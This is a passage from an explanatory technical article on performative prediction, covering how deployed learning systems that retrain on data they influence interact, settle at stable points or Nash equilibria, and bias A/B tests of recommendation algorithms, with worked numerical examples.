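# When several deployed learning systems change the data they all train on: predicting and steering the outcome

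## How deployed models come to share and shape their training data

A predictive model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past data. Lenders use such models to score applicants, video services to choose what plays next, and advertisers to decide what to bid. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect. This assumption often fails for models of people, because people respond to a model's output, and their responses are logged and used to train the next model. *Performative prediction* is prediction in which deploying a model changes the data its owner will later use to evaluate and retrain it. When several organisations run models over the same people, each model also changes the others' data, so an owner who understands one system thoroughly may still be unable to predict how it will change.

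### The loop, with one learner and then two

A video service might deploy a model that predicts how many minutes of short clips a visitor will watch, and schedule clips to match. Visitors respond partly to the clips themselves and partly to how many are offered. The service logs what they watch, and some weeks later its engineers fit a new model to the recent log and deploy it. The new model therefore learns from behaviour that the old model helped to produce. We call a system that repeats this loop a *learner* and the refitting step *retraining*.

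A prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant its model rates as a likely defaulter. The rate is meant to cover the risk, but it also makes default more likely. A traffic forecast tends to have the opposite effect, because drivers switch to a road that is forecast to be clear and fill it up. Both effects can occur in one hospital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a readmission model whose high-risk warnings prompt follow-up care, so that the patient does not come back and the warning looks wrong if judged by the log alone. It also describes a mortality model whose forecasts can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so that the patient dies and the log appears to confirm the forecast.

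The model also creates gaps in the log. A lender only finds out whether people repay if it lent them money, so its next model trains on the applicants the last one approved.

If a second video service has the same visitors, each company's retraining can come to depend on the other's, even if the companies share no data and don't coordinate. A visitor who has spent the week watching long runs of clips on one app may bring the habit to the other, where it is logged as ordinary demand. The second company's next model fits the longer watching and schedules more clips, and some of the effect returns to the first service through visitors whom neither company controls.

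### The same loop in symbols

Let w be the list of numbers that define a deployed model, and let z be one logged observation. A *loss*, ℓ(w; z), measures how badly w fits z. The usual loss for a model that predicts a quantity is the squared error. In the simplest case, w is a single number and the squared error is (w − z)². The average squared error is then smallest when w is the average of the data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over one fixed data distribution, D.

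Perdomo and colleagues changed one thing. In place of D they put a *distribution map*, D(w): a rule that gives, for every model one might deploy, the data that would follow. Retraining then produces a sequence of models, one per round t:

wₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises E[ℓ(w; z)], where z comes from D(wₜ)

The symbol E means the average. The old model wₜ determines which data appear, and the new model wₜ₊₁ is the best fit to them. With two learners, A and B, the map takes both models as inputs. A's data come from DA(wA, wB) and B's from DB(wA, wB). Each learner minimises its own loss on its own data.

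Once the data depend on the model, a learner can predict well in two ways. It can fit the data as they stand (learning), or it can deploy a model that moves the data to where they are easier to predict (steering). These terms come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. Plain retraining optimizes only the fit. It moves the data too, but its formula omits that effect. This omission distinguishes the stable points of retraining from Nash equilibria, in which every learner has accounted for its own effect on the data.

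The distribution map is a strong simplification. It assumes that the same models always produce the same data, regardless of which models ran before them. Some researchers have built versions in which the new data also depend on the old data. The map also ignores the time people take to react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), estimates that this may be hours for drivers following a navigation app and years for loan applicants working out what a lender rewards.

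In practice, hardly anyone knows the map for a real system. Recording it would require deploying many models in turn on live users, which is expensive and sometimes unethical, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a dataset this way. Experiments in the field mostly use an invented map, or a real dataset with an invented reaction added to it. The theorems about these loops are therefore better supported than any claim that a particular market satisfies their assumptions.

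### Where the idea comes from

Economists met this problem long before learning systems existed. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible using economic theory and statistics alone. An authoritative published forecast would cause economic activity that changed the predicted outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948.

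Two separate papers in 1954 gave a formal reply to Morgenstern. Herbert Simon, who said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices. All three concluded that a public forecast can come true even though it changes the outcome, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps.

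Suppose the forecast is a single number, a vote share p between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the actual share after that forecast is published. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. If R(p) changes without jumps as p rises from 0 to 1, it must therefore equal p at some point. For example, if sympathy for the underdog makes the result 0.9 minus half the forecast, publishing 0.9 brings about a result of 0.45, while publishing 0.6 brings about exactly 0.6.

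The condition about jumps can fail in practice. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that a doctor who treats every patient above some risk score creates a jump at that score. The papers of 1954 also did not explain how to find the self-consistent forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) supplied an efficient method that works even with jumps, as long as the forecaster may randomise. It also showed that a forecast can match the outcomes it brings about and still explain none of the variation among them.

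Engineers came to the subject through systems that behaved oddly in production. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) examines the ads beside search results on Microsoft's Bing. The system basically multiplies each advertiser's bid by a model's estimate of the chance of a click, and uses the product to decide which ads to show and where. The estimates therefore affect which clicks the system records. Over a longer period, they also affect whether users come back, what return advertisers get and therefore what they bid next, and what data the next click model trains on. When advertisers use learning programs to set their bids, the loop includes several learners.

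Bottou and colleagues also showed that the logs of such a system can badly mislead. From three hours of traffic, they took two groups of 2,000 result pages, one in which the model had given the top ad a high chance of a click and one in which it had given a low chance. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of the pages with a strong top ad and on 6.2% of the others, so a strong top ad seemed to increase clicks on the ad below it. But the order reversed when the researchers split the pages by the model's estimate for the second ad. Where that estimate was low, users clicked the second ad on 4.8% of the pages with a strong top ad and 5.1% of the others. Where it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%. The most likely explanation is that people who search with an intention to buy click more on everything, and the model's estimates already reflected this. A log produced under one model is therefore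 poor evidence of what users would do under another.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) distinguishes the loop that a model forms with its own training data from hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. In one example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews. In the other, two investment companies each use a stock-prediction model, and an improvement or a bug in one model may change how the other trades. The paper adds that such loops are harder to detect when they work slowly, as they may when the owners seldom update their models.

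"Performative Prediction", a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, set out a mathematical framework for how a deployed model changes the data it is trained on. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences that carry out an act when spoken, such as "I apologise". The framework covered only one learner, and papers covering several learners followed in 2022.

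### Three arrangements of learners and people

Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish three arrangements of several learners, which differ in whose models affect whose data, and illustrate them with banks.

**One shared population.** All the banks compete for the same customers and observe the same data, D(w₁, …, wₙ), which depend on all their models. Piliouras and Yu (2022) introduced this version in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. They had in mind hedge funds that all predict the same prices and move them by trading on the predictions. In their equations, the outcome depends on a baseline minus the sum of the funds' models, each weighted by an influence parameter, which can be read as the fund's capital. If the learners also use the same loss and the same kind of model, and the best fit is unique, one round of full retraining gives them all the same model, however different their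 models were at the start. Piliouras and Yu's learners adjust their models gradually, so their models can differ for longer.

**Separate populations that react to everyone.** Each bank has its own customers, but they also respond to what the other banks offer. Bank i therefore sees data from its own map, Dᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ), which depends on every bank's model. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. Its examples are universities, whose applicants shape one application to please several admissions offices, and ride-hailing platforms, whose passengers and drivers compare prices across apps. Learners in this arrangement can remain different permanently. Narang and colleagues assume that every learner knows the others' models, because if the public can react to a model, so can a competitor. That is plausible for posted prices but much less so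 for a recommender, whose users see only its output. Wang and colleagues later generalised the arrangement to a network in which only linked learners affect each other's data.

**Isolated populations, one common model.** Each bank's customers react only to that bank, so its data come from Dᵢ(wᵢ). The banks' problems would be unrelated if they didn't want to deploy the same model everywhere, for instance to standardise lending. They look for the model with the smallest loss averaged over all the populations. Li and colleagues studied this cooperative case in 2022. The learners influence each other only through the banks' agreement, so ending the agreement would end the influence, which is harder to end in the other two arrangements.

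Real markets mix shared and separate users. Two video apps, for example, may have many users in common and some of their own, so an analyst has to decide which overlaps are large enough to model.

### Two video platforms

A small example makes the loop concrete enough to compute by hand. Platforms A and B each set one number, w: the minutes of short video per visit that the platform's model predicts and that the platform then schedules. Users respond by watching z minutes:

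zA = 1 + 0.2wA + 0.5wB

zB = 1 + 0.6wA + 0.1wB

The 1 is what users would watch if neither platform influenced them. The other numbers, all invented, give the extra minutes watched for each minute scheduled. On A, each minute that B schedules adds half a minute of watching, while each minute that A schedules adds only a fifth of a minute. All four influences are positive, so these predictions are self-fulfilling. A traffic example would need negative influences. Each platform has its own log, and both models affect both logs, so this is a case of separate data that react to everyone.

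Both platforms use squared error, so the best fit to the latest data is the z just observed, and retraining sets w to that value. Suppose both start at 1.

| Round | Each platform schedules (w) | Users watch on each (z) | Prediction error (z − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.19 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 0.34 |

In the first round A's users watch 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 minutes and B's watch 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7. The platforms stay equal only because they start equal and both pairs of influences add up to 0.7. If B starts at 2 instead, A's users watch 2.2 minutes in the first round and 2.34 in the second, while B's watch 1.8 and then 2.5. B's engineers would see their number fall and then jump, even though they hadn't changed their method.

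If B instead schedules no short video, wB stays at 0. A's figures are then 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248, and the rise nearly stops after two rounds. Most of the growth in the table therefore comes from the traffic between the platforms. The sizes of the four influences determine whether such growth levels off.

The example leaves out a lot, including differences between users, the time they take to form habits and the limited hours in their day. Its form is standard in the theory, though. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses the same set-up of squared loss and observations that are weighted sums of the deployed models, without the constant 1, to compare its convergence test with an earlier one. The constant affects the level the numbers move towards, but not how a disturbance passes from one platform to the other.

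Rounds are also slow in practice. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that pace, the three rounds in the table would take about a month and give A's analysts only three points to study. If they plotted minutes watched against minutes scheduled, the points would lie exactly on a straight line, with 0.7 more minutes watched for each extra minute scheduled. A's own schedule causes only 0.2 of those 0.7 minutes. The other 0.5 comes from B's schedule, which rose in step with A's and isn't recorded in A's log.

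## Choosing what counts as a settled outcome

In the example of the two video platforms, each rise in the schedules is 0.7 times the one before, so the schedules level off at 3.33 minutes. This happens if the engineers only refit their models to the log. If they also consider how their own schedule changes what people watch, the platforms can settle at a different point. Neither outcome is necessarily good for the two companies together or for their users. Anyone forecasting where such systems will settle therefore has to specify which kind of settled outcome they mean.

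### Three definitions

A set of models is *performatively stable* if each model is the best fit to the data that all of them together produce. Retraining then returns the same models. For the platforms, this means that w equals z on both sides, which happens only at 3.33 minutes each. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that stability is easy to check. Each company can collect data under current conditions, refit its model, and see whether the new model does better on those data than the deployed one. It can do this with its own log, without knowing its rival's model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the deployed model always looks best on the data it helped produce, even if another model would have had a smaller loss on the data produced by deploying that model instead.

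A set of models is a *Nash equilibrium* if no learner can reduce its loss by changing its model while the others keep theirs, taking into account how the change would alter the data. This is hard to check, because logs don't show what would have happened under a different model, and rivals seldom keep their models fixed while a company experiments. When there is only one learner, researchers call a model's loss on the data it brings about its *performative risk*, and they call a model that minimizes this risk *performatively optimal*.

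The *total optimum* is the set of models with the smallest sum of losses. Game theorists call it the social optimum, but the sum covers only the learners' losses, so it reflects users' interests only if someone has written them into those losses. Separate companies have no particular reason to reach the total optimum, so it is useful for judging outcomes but not for predicting them.

Whether to forecast a stable point or a Nash equilibrium depends on how each company picks its next model. If a company refits to the log, a stable point is the natural guess. If it tries several schedules on live traffic and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss, a Nash equilibrium is the better guess, because this method takes the company's influence on the data into account even if nobody there has modelled it.

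### Fit and influence

Narang and colleagues separate the two ideas with a little calculus. Let Lᵢ be learner i's average loss on the data that all the deployed models produce. If learner i changes its model slightly, Lᵢ changes for two reasons, so its slope has two parts:

slope of Lᵢ = Pᵢ + Qᵢ

Pᵢ is the effect on learner i's loss of fitting the present data better or worse, with the data held fixed. Qᵢ is the effect on that loss of the learner's own model changing the data, with the model inside the loss held fixed. When the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the best models are not at the edge of the allowed range, stability means Pᵢ is zero for every learner. A Nash equilibrium requires Pᵢ + Qᵢ to be zero for every learner.

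With squared error, (wA − zA)², platform A has PA = 2(wA − zA). Each extra minute that A schedules adds 0.2 minutes of watching, so QA = −0.4(wA − zA). Both parts are zero when A's prediction is exactly right, and the same holds for B. The Nash equilibrium is therefore also 3.33 minutes each. Both errors are zero there, so it is also the total optimum for the platforms.

This agreement depends on the perfect fit. When a model can't predict perfectly even in private, a stable model need not be optimal, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give as a difference between machine learning and the economists' work of 1954. An example adapted from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows the difference between stable and optimal. Suppose a platform without rivals schedules w minutes of viewing for each user. Users watch 4 minutes on average whatever it schedules, but the standard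 deviation of their viewing times is w minutes. The average squared difference between scheduled and watched time is then (w − 4)² + w². Retraining leads to w = 4, where this error is 16. Scheduling 2 minutes misses the average by 2, but it makes users' viewing times similar enough that the error falls to 8.

### A reward for watching time

Now suppose the platforms earn money from watching time, and each has the loss w²/2 − wz. This loss equals half the squared error, (w − z)²/2, minus z²/2. The subtracted term, z²/2, is a reward that grows with the minutes watched.

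The reward makes no difference to plain retraining. When engineers refit the model, z is a number already in the log, so every candidate w receives the same −z²/2 and the reward can't affect which one comes out best. In terms of the split, PA is now wA − zA, which is zero at the same point as before, and both platforms still end at 3.33 minutes. Miller and colleagues point out that, in general, a term that depends only on the data leaves the stable points where they were. They had in mind terms that protect people, such as a lender's penalty for a high default rate. That penalty wouldn't affect plain retraining either. It is therefore hard to predict a company's behaviour from its loss function without also knowing how it chooses models.

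The reward does matter to a platform that foresees its influence. A's loss falls by wA for every extra minute watched, and each minute it schedules adds 0.2 minutes of watching, so QA = −0.2wA. For B, QB = −0.1wB. Setting P + Q to zero for both gives

0.6wA − 0.5wB = 1

0.8wB − 0.6wA = 1

The solution is wA = 7.22 and wB = 6.67, and users watch 5.78 minutes on A and 6.00 on B. The table compares this with three other cases.

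| How the platforms choose | A schedules | B schedules | Users watch on A | Users watch on B | Sum of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both retrain | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | −11.1 |
| Only A foresees its influence | 5.83 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 | −22.7 |
| Both foresee their influence | 7.22 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 6.00 | −33.4 |
| One owner runs both, limit of 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | −60.0 |

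In the second row, A's foresight alone makes B's users watch half as much again as in the first.

When both platforms foresee their influence, A schedules 1.44 minutes more than its users watch. This gap equals the size of QA, 0.2 times 7.22. Retraining would remove it, so in this model a lasting gap between prediction and outcome is a sign of steering. In a real log, a poorly fitting model could also cause one.

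The last row needs a limit because the total loss has no finite minimum. A single owner would also count the effect of A's schedule on B, where each minute scheduled on A adds 0.6 minutes of watching. If both platforms schedule w minutes, the total loss is −0.4w² − 2w, which keeps falling as w grows. The limit has to come from outside the equations, such as from the length of the day. Competition keeps viewing lower here because each platform ignores the viewing it creates for the other.

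Each row is better than the one above by the platforms' measure, but we can't tell from the model whether users would agree. Without any influence, they would watch 1 minute. If that is what they would choose on reflection, each row is worse than the one above, but if they come to value the extra clips, each row may be better.

### When the stable point is the worst one

Retraining leaves the platforms somewhat worse off in the table, but the harm can be much larger. Miller and colleagues give an example with one learner and the same form of loss, w²/2 − wz. Users watch z = 0.6w, without the constant 1. Each retraining multiplies w by 0.6, so the model moves steadily towards 0, the only stable point. But on the data it produces, a model w has the loss w²/2 − 0.6w², or −0.1w², which is 0 at w = 0 and negative everywhere else. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model available. The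 wider the range of allowed models, the larger the gap between its loss and the lowest achievable loss.

The same thing happens whenever the influence in this example lies between one half and 1. Retraining converges if the influence is below 1, but the performative risk is convex only if the influence is at most one half. Convexity lets a learner find the best model by moving downhill. Miller and colleagues prove that this factor of two between the thresholds holds more generally, under a condition on how the data from intermediate models compare with a blend of the data from the models on either side. Convergence therefore doesn't show that a learner has reached a good model, even for the learner itself.

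Perdomo found a similar case in forecasting, with a perfectly calibrated forecast. The forecaster announces a probability p that an event will happen. If p is at most 0.5, the event's actual probability is p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it is p − 0.01, so no announced probability is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and this forecast is stable. But it makes the event as unpredictable as a coin toss, with an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible here. Announcing 0 or 1 instead makes the event almost impossible or almost certain and cuts the error to 0.01. Both announcements have the same squared error, although the difference between them would matter a great deal if the event were an illness.

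These cases are contrived, but Miller and colleagues also compared the methods on a simulated lender whose applicants adjust their applications in response to its model. Even when the applicants reacted very weakly, methods designed to find the optimum produced clearly more accurate models than two versions of gradient descent designed to reach stability.

Nobody has a general rule for when stable points are also optimal, and Farina and Perdomo (2026) list this as an open question in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They show that a wide range of ordinary learning algorithms lead to stability if one accepts a random mixture of models instead of a single model. In any class of markets where stable points are also optimal, the same algorithms would therefore find the optimum.

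They give one small example where this happens. An event occurs if the forecast is at most one half and doesn't occur otherwise. A forecaster who refits only to the latest outcome therefore alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 forever. If the forecaster refits to the whole history instead, the forecasts cluster just below one half, which is also the forecast with the smallest squared error.

### Finding a Nash equilibrium

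Learners that foresee their influence may still fail to find an equilibrium. Narang and colleagues note that, generally speaking, a Nash equilibrium can be computed only in *monotone* games. The platforms with the reward for watching time show what this means. A's slope is 0.6wA − 0.5wB − 1, and B's is 0.8wB − 0.6wA − 1. Take any two pairs of schedules, which differ by a minutes on A and b minutes on B. Multiply the change in each platform's slope by the change in its schedule, and add the results:

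0.6a² − 1.1ab + 0.8b²

The game is monotone if this sum is never negative. It is *strongly* monotone if the sum is always at least some fixed positive multiple of a² + b², and here the sum is at least 0.14(a² + b²). A strongly monotone game has only one Nash equilibrium (given a bounded range of models), and learners will reach it if each takes small enough steps down its own slope.

Narang and colleagues also give a general test. It combines every learner's sensitivity and curvature into one number, which must be below one half, and adds a condition on the Q terms. The platforms meet the condition on Q but fail the test because their number is the square root of 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1², or about 0.81. Their game is still strongly monotone, so failing the test doesn't show that an equilibrium can't be reached.

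How quickly learners reach the equilibrium depends on what they know. Narang and colleagues study three methods. To compare them, let d be the total number of parameters across all the models and ε the tolerated squared distance from the equilibrium.

The *derivative-free* method assumes the least. Each learner changes its model slightly in a random direction, deploys it and observes only its loss. It then moves in the directions that gave lower losses. The number of rounds grows as d²/ε².

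The second method needs d/ε rounds, but it assumes the data are a weighted sum of the models plus noise and every learner knows its own weight. Platform A would need to know its own weight, 0.2, but not platform B's, 0.5, because the minutes A observes already reflect whatever B does. With a step size of 1, A's next schedule is the minutes just watched plus 0.2 times its last schedule. If both platforms start from 3.33 and use this rule, they move to 4.00 and 3.67, then to 4.43 and 4.13, and so on up to 7.22 and 6.67.

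The *adaptive* method doesn't require learners to know the weights in advance. In every round, each learner collects data twice, once under its current model and once after adding random noise to it. The learner uses the difference between the two sets of data to improve its estimate of the weights, then uses the latest estimate to take its next step. The amount of data needed still grows as d/ε. The noise also solves the problem that A's analysts had with their straight line, because the schedules no longer move in step if each platform adds its own independent noise.

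With 100 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, and ignoring constants, the derivative-free method needs about 100 million rounds and the others about 10,000. At a few dozen deployments a year, even 10,000 rounds would take centuries. The guarantees are useful in practice only for small models, or for companies that can change their models far more often. Miller and colleagues found a similar contrast with their simulated lender. A method that first estimated how applicants react and then optimised offline needed a few thousand samples when reactions were weak, while a derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million.

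### Uber and Lyft in Boston

Narang and colleagues also compared the three kinds of outcome in a simulated market based on public data about Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Each firm chooses how far to move its price from a nominal level at each of eleven locations. Its loss is essentially the negative of its revenue, plus a penalty for large price changes. Baseline demand comes from the real rides, but the response to prices is assumed, using a rule of thumb that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%. A higher price at one firm raises demand at the other, and locations do not affect each other. The published results are for rides with a nominal price of $10.

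Each algorithm ran from twenty random starting points. The adaptive method approached the Nash equilibrium almost exactly as fast as the method that was given the firms' own effects, and both outperformed the derivative-free method.

They then divided the two firms' total loss at each equilibrium by their total loss at the optimum, a ratio known as the *price of anarchy*. Because revenue counts as a negative loss, a ratio below 1 is the share of the best possible result that the firms achieve. The ratio was 0.899 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 at the stable one. Narang and colleagues consider these fairly close and leave open how the two equilibria compare in general. A different rule of thumb for demand could well change the gap.

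This total does not include passengers. In the model, a firm that raises its price sends some riders to its rival, so a single owner of both firms would charge more than the two charge at the Nash equilibrium. Foresight alone lowers prices, because a firm that only retrains sets its price in proportion to the demand it observes, without accounting for the riders its own price drives away. Foresight led the video platforms to push more on their users because their own influence on demand was positive, whereas here a firm's influence on its own demand is negative.

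In the last experiment, firms ignored some of these effects. A completely myopic firm sets prices from the basic demand alone, as if no price had any influence, whereas retraining uses the demand that results from the prices. Whenever at least one firm was completely myopic, at least one firm earned less after both moved to the Nash equilibrium, and the firm that lost was the one that had already been foresighted. The equations suggest that this happens because a myopic firm charges too much and its rival gains the riders it loses.

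The result changed when the myopic firm counted its own effect on demand and ignored only its rival's. Both firms then earned more at the Nash equilibrium. They charged higher prices and served fewer rides at most locations.

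## Measuring how strongly the models affect each other's data

To predict where the two video platforms will settle, an analyst needs each separate influence in the example: 0.2 and 0.5 on A's data, and 0.6 and 0.1 on B's. Perdomo and colleagues call the general version of such a number the *sensitivity* of the data to a model. It is an upper limit on how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. They measure the move by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn the old set of observations into the new one. With two learners there are four sensitivities, one for each pairing of a deployed model with a set of data. The analyst uses them to build the influence matrix, which helps to test whether retraining will settle.

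A can't estimate these effects from its own log while the two schedules rise in step, however much data it has. Randomly changing A's schedule solves only part of the problem. If A adds a minute in randomly chosen weeks and B's schedule stays the same, viewing rises in those weeks by 0.2 minutes on A and 0.6 on B, but only B's log records the increase on B. To find the 0.5, the effect of B's schedule on viewing on A, A would have to see B's schedule and B would have to vary it independently, so neither company can fill in the whole table alone.

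The measured effect also depends on how long the experiment lasts. If A adds a minute permanently, B's engineers eventually refit to the longer viewing they observe and schedule 0.67 minutes more. This adds 0.33 minutes of viewing on A, so the total effect is 0.53 rather than 0.2. A test that gives the extra minute to a random half of A's users would still measure 0.2 if B schedules the same amount for everyone, because both halves would receive B's response. The influence matrix should use 0.2, but a decision about whether to give every user the longer schedule should use 0.53.

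### When both algorithms in a test learn from the same data

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares the average outcomes. The difference gives the effect of switching everyone to the new version only if each user's outcome depends solely on the version that user gets. Tests of recommendation algorithms often violate this condition because companies train both versions on data pooled from both groups. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). This is the best-documented case of learners changing each other's data, because one company runs both learners and can see everything they log.

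Their model gives the outcome of user i, such as minutes watched, as

Yᵢ = β(a) + δ(a)M + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ γ(a, b)

Here, a is the algorithm that serves user i, and b is the one that serves another user j. The term β(a) is a's basic performance, M is the number of items a can recommend, and δ(a) is a's gain from each extra item. The link sᵢⱼ measures how much j's data inform i's recommendations, and γ(a, b) is what a gains from data produced under b.

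Suppose a new algorithm shows more untried videos than the old one. This reduces each user's enjoyable viewing by 1 minute but gives the system more useful data. Training either algorithm on data from users of the new one adds 4 minutes of viewing per user, while data from users of the old one add 2. Assume also that each user's links add up to 1 and that both algorithms benefit equally from a large catalogue. Switching everyone to the new algorithm would then change viewing by −1 + 4 − 2, a gain of 1 minute per user. In an ordinary test with half the users on each algorithm, both algorithms learn from the same mixture of data, which adds 3 minutes to each. The two groups therefore differ only by the 1-minute loss, and the company rejects the better algorithm.

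Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that restrict what each algorithm can learn from the other's users. The table applies their formulas to this example.

| Design | How it works | Measured effect (true effect +1) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Both algorithms train on all data | −1 | Each learns from the other's users |
| Cluster-randomised | Users with similar tastes get the same algorithm | +0.8 if a tenth of the links cross clusters | Fewer independent units, so wider margins of error |
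| Data-diverted | Each algorithm trains only on its own users' data | 0 | Each has less data than it would after a full switch |
| User-corpus co-diverted | As above, and each group sees only its own half of the items | 0 | Less data and a smaller catalogue |

Clustering can severely reduce precision. Brennan and colleagues give a rough rule that the standard error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so dividing a million users into 100 equal clusters would make it about 100 times as large. Data diversion keeps individual users as units, but it understates the advantage of an algorithm whose data are especially valuable, because that algorithm gets only half of them. Co-diversion would also understate any advantage the new algorithm had in using a large catalogue.

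Brennan and colleagues then simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, with ten new items arriving in each period. They compared four algorithms: one that had access to every user's tastes, one that recommended at random, and two that learned from past choices, either by matching similar items or by matching similar users. Recommendations were random for the first ten periods, before the test began. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overestimated the rate at which users took up recommendations nearly tenfold. All three designs reduced the bias. In the main setting, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, but the other two designs could introduce a bias in the opposite direction, while clustering didn't. The ranking of the designs depended on which pair of algorithms was compared and how distinctly users' tastes fell into groups.

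The field evidence comes from a commercial recommender with millions of users. In a test with a 25% treatment share, the company assigned whole countries at random and boosted recently published content in the treated ones. Control countries whose users had shared more content with treated countries before the test engaged more with the boosted content during it. Among treated countries, the relationship was close to zero. The result in the control countries suggests that the algorithms affected each other, because otherwise engagement with recent content there should not have depended on what the treated countries watched.

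The likely explanation is that users in treated countries tried the new content, the shared model learned which of it was good, and the control algorithm began recommending it to people with similar tastes. A worldwide rise in interest in new content could also have raised engagement in the control countries, but it would not obviously explain why the relationship was absent in treated ones. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof. It does suggest that influence can run mostly from the exploring algorithm to the non-exploring one.

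### Reweighting the shared data

Splitting the data wastes any observations that both algorithms could have used. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes keeping the data pooled and weighting each observation by how likely it was to come from the group whose algorithm is being trained. Suppose half the users are in each group, and 60% of the videos shown by the new algorithm are long, against 40% for the old one. Half of the pooled videos are then long, and each of these has a 0.6 chance of having come from the new algorithm. Dividing by that group's share of users, 0.5, gives a long video a weight of 1.2 when the new algorithm trains. A short video gets 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. With these weights, long videos make up 60% of the training data, as they would if the new algorithm had served everyone. When the old algorithm trains, long videos get a weight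 of 0.8 and short ones 1.2.

In practice the company must train another model to estimate these chances. Si measures efficiency by the average square of the weights, and proves that, if the estimates are right, no other weights that restore the correct mix of data have a smaller average square. If both algorithms show the same things, every weight is 1 and both can use all the data.

Si tested the method on a simulated video service that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions, the chance that a user finishes the video and the time the user will spend on it. The two versions gave finishing slightly different weights, 10 and 9. Si ran the test 100 times, with 1.28 million users each time. The table shows the results for the share of short videos watched. The last column comes from separate tests of two identical algorithms, in which a correct procedure should report a difference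 about 5% of the time.

| Training during the test | Bias (percentage points) | Spread between repeated tests (standard deviation, points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| None, models frozen | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| On separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| On weighted pooled data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Weighting removed most of the bias with much less noise than separate training. When only 20% of users got the new algorithm, a common way to start a test, the bias of separate training grew to −1.9 points, about as large as with pooling, while the bias of weighting stayed at 0.2.

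The false alarms are a serious problem, though. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.1 points for every method, far below the actual spread for the two methods that train separate models. It treats users as independent, but everyone in a group shares a model, so chance variation in its training shifts all their outcomes together. For the other two measures in the simulation, weighting gave false alarms in 9% and 11% of tests. Companies would need a better formula for the standard error before they could rely on weighting. They would also have to train two recommendation models besides the one that estimates the weights, which takes a lot of computation when the models are large.

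### When a biased test still picks the better algorithm

A company may not need to know the exact effect if the test picks the better algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies when it does. A *bandit* algorithm learns by trying options and seeing how well each one works. The paper's running example is a website that recommends one of several cleaning companies to each customer and learns from the ratings. The algorithm has to balance exploring companies it knows little about against exploiting the one with the best ratings so far. Its *regret* is the total customer satisfaction lost compared with recommending the best company every time.

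A purely greedy algorithm always recommends the company with the highest average rating. If the best company gets a poor first rating, the algorithm may never recommend it again, so the algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of customers. The expected regret of a well-tuned algorithm that sometimes picks at random grows only with the logarithm of that number.

The comparison reverses when the two share data. The greedy algorithm now gets the ratings from the other's random trials without having to send its own customers to bad companies. Li and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stops growing, while the exploring algorithm's regret still grows at least logarithmically. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, even though it would be far worse if it served everyone. But if the worse algorithm's fault is exploring too much, its unnecessary trials still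 add to its own regret, and in the cases they analysed the test correctly identifies the better algorithm.

Companies often start a test with a small group and gradually move more users to the version that looks better. If average performance across all users falls during this shift, the test has probably picked the wrong winner, because the apparent winner depended on exploration that is now disappearing. Checking for this drop doesn't require separate training, but it exposes more users to an algorithm that may be worse. The proofs concern average results for standard bandit algorithms in a fixed environment. A real recommender's performance could also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a change of season.

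Li and colleagues also consider switching all users back and forth between the two algorithms. Only one algorithm would then run at a time, but a customer might buy in one period because of a recommendation made in the previous one. Demand also changes over time, so an algorithm that happened to run in a rainy week would get credit for the extra umbrellas sold.

### How far one company can move its users

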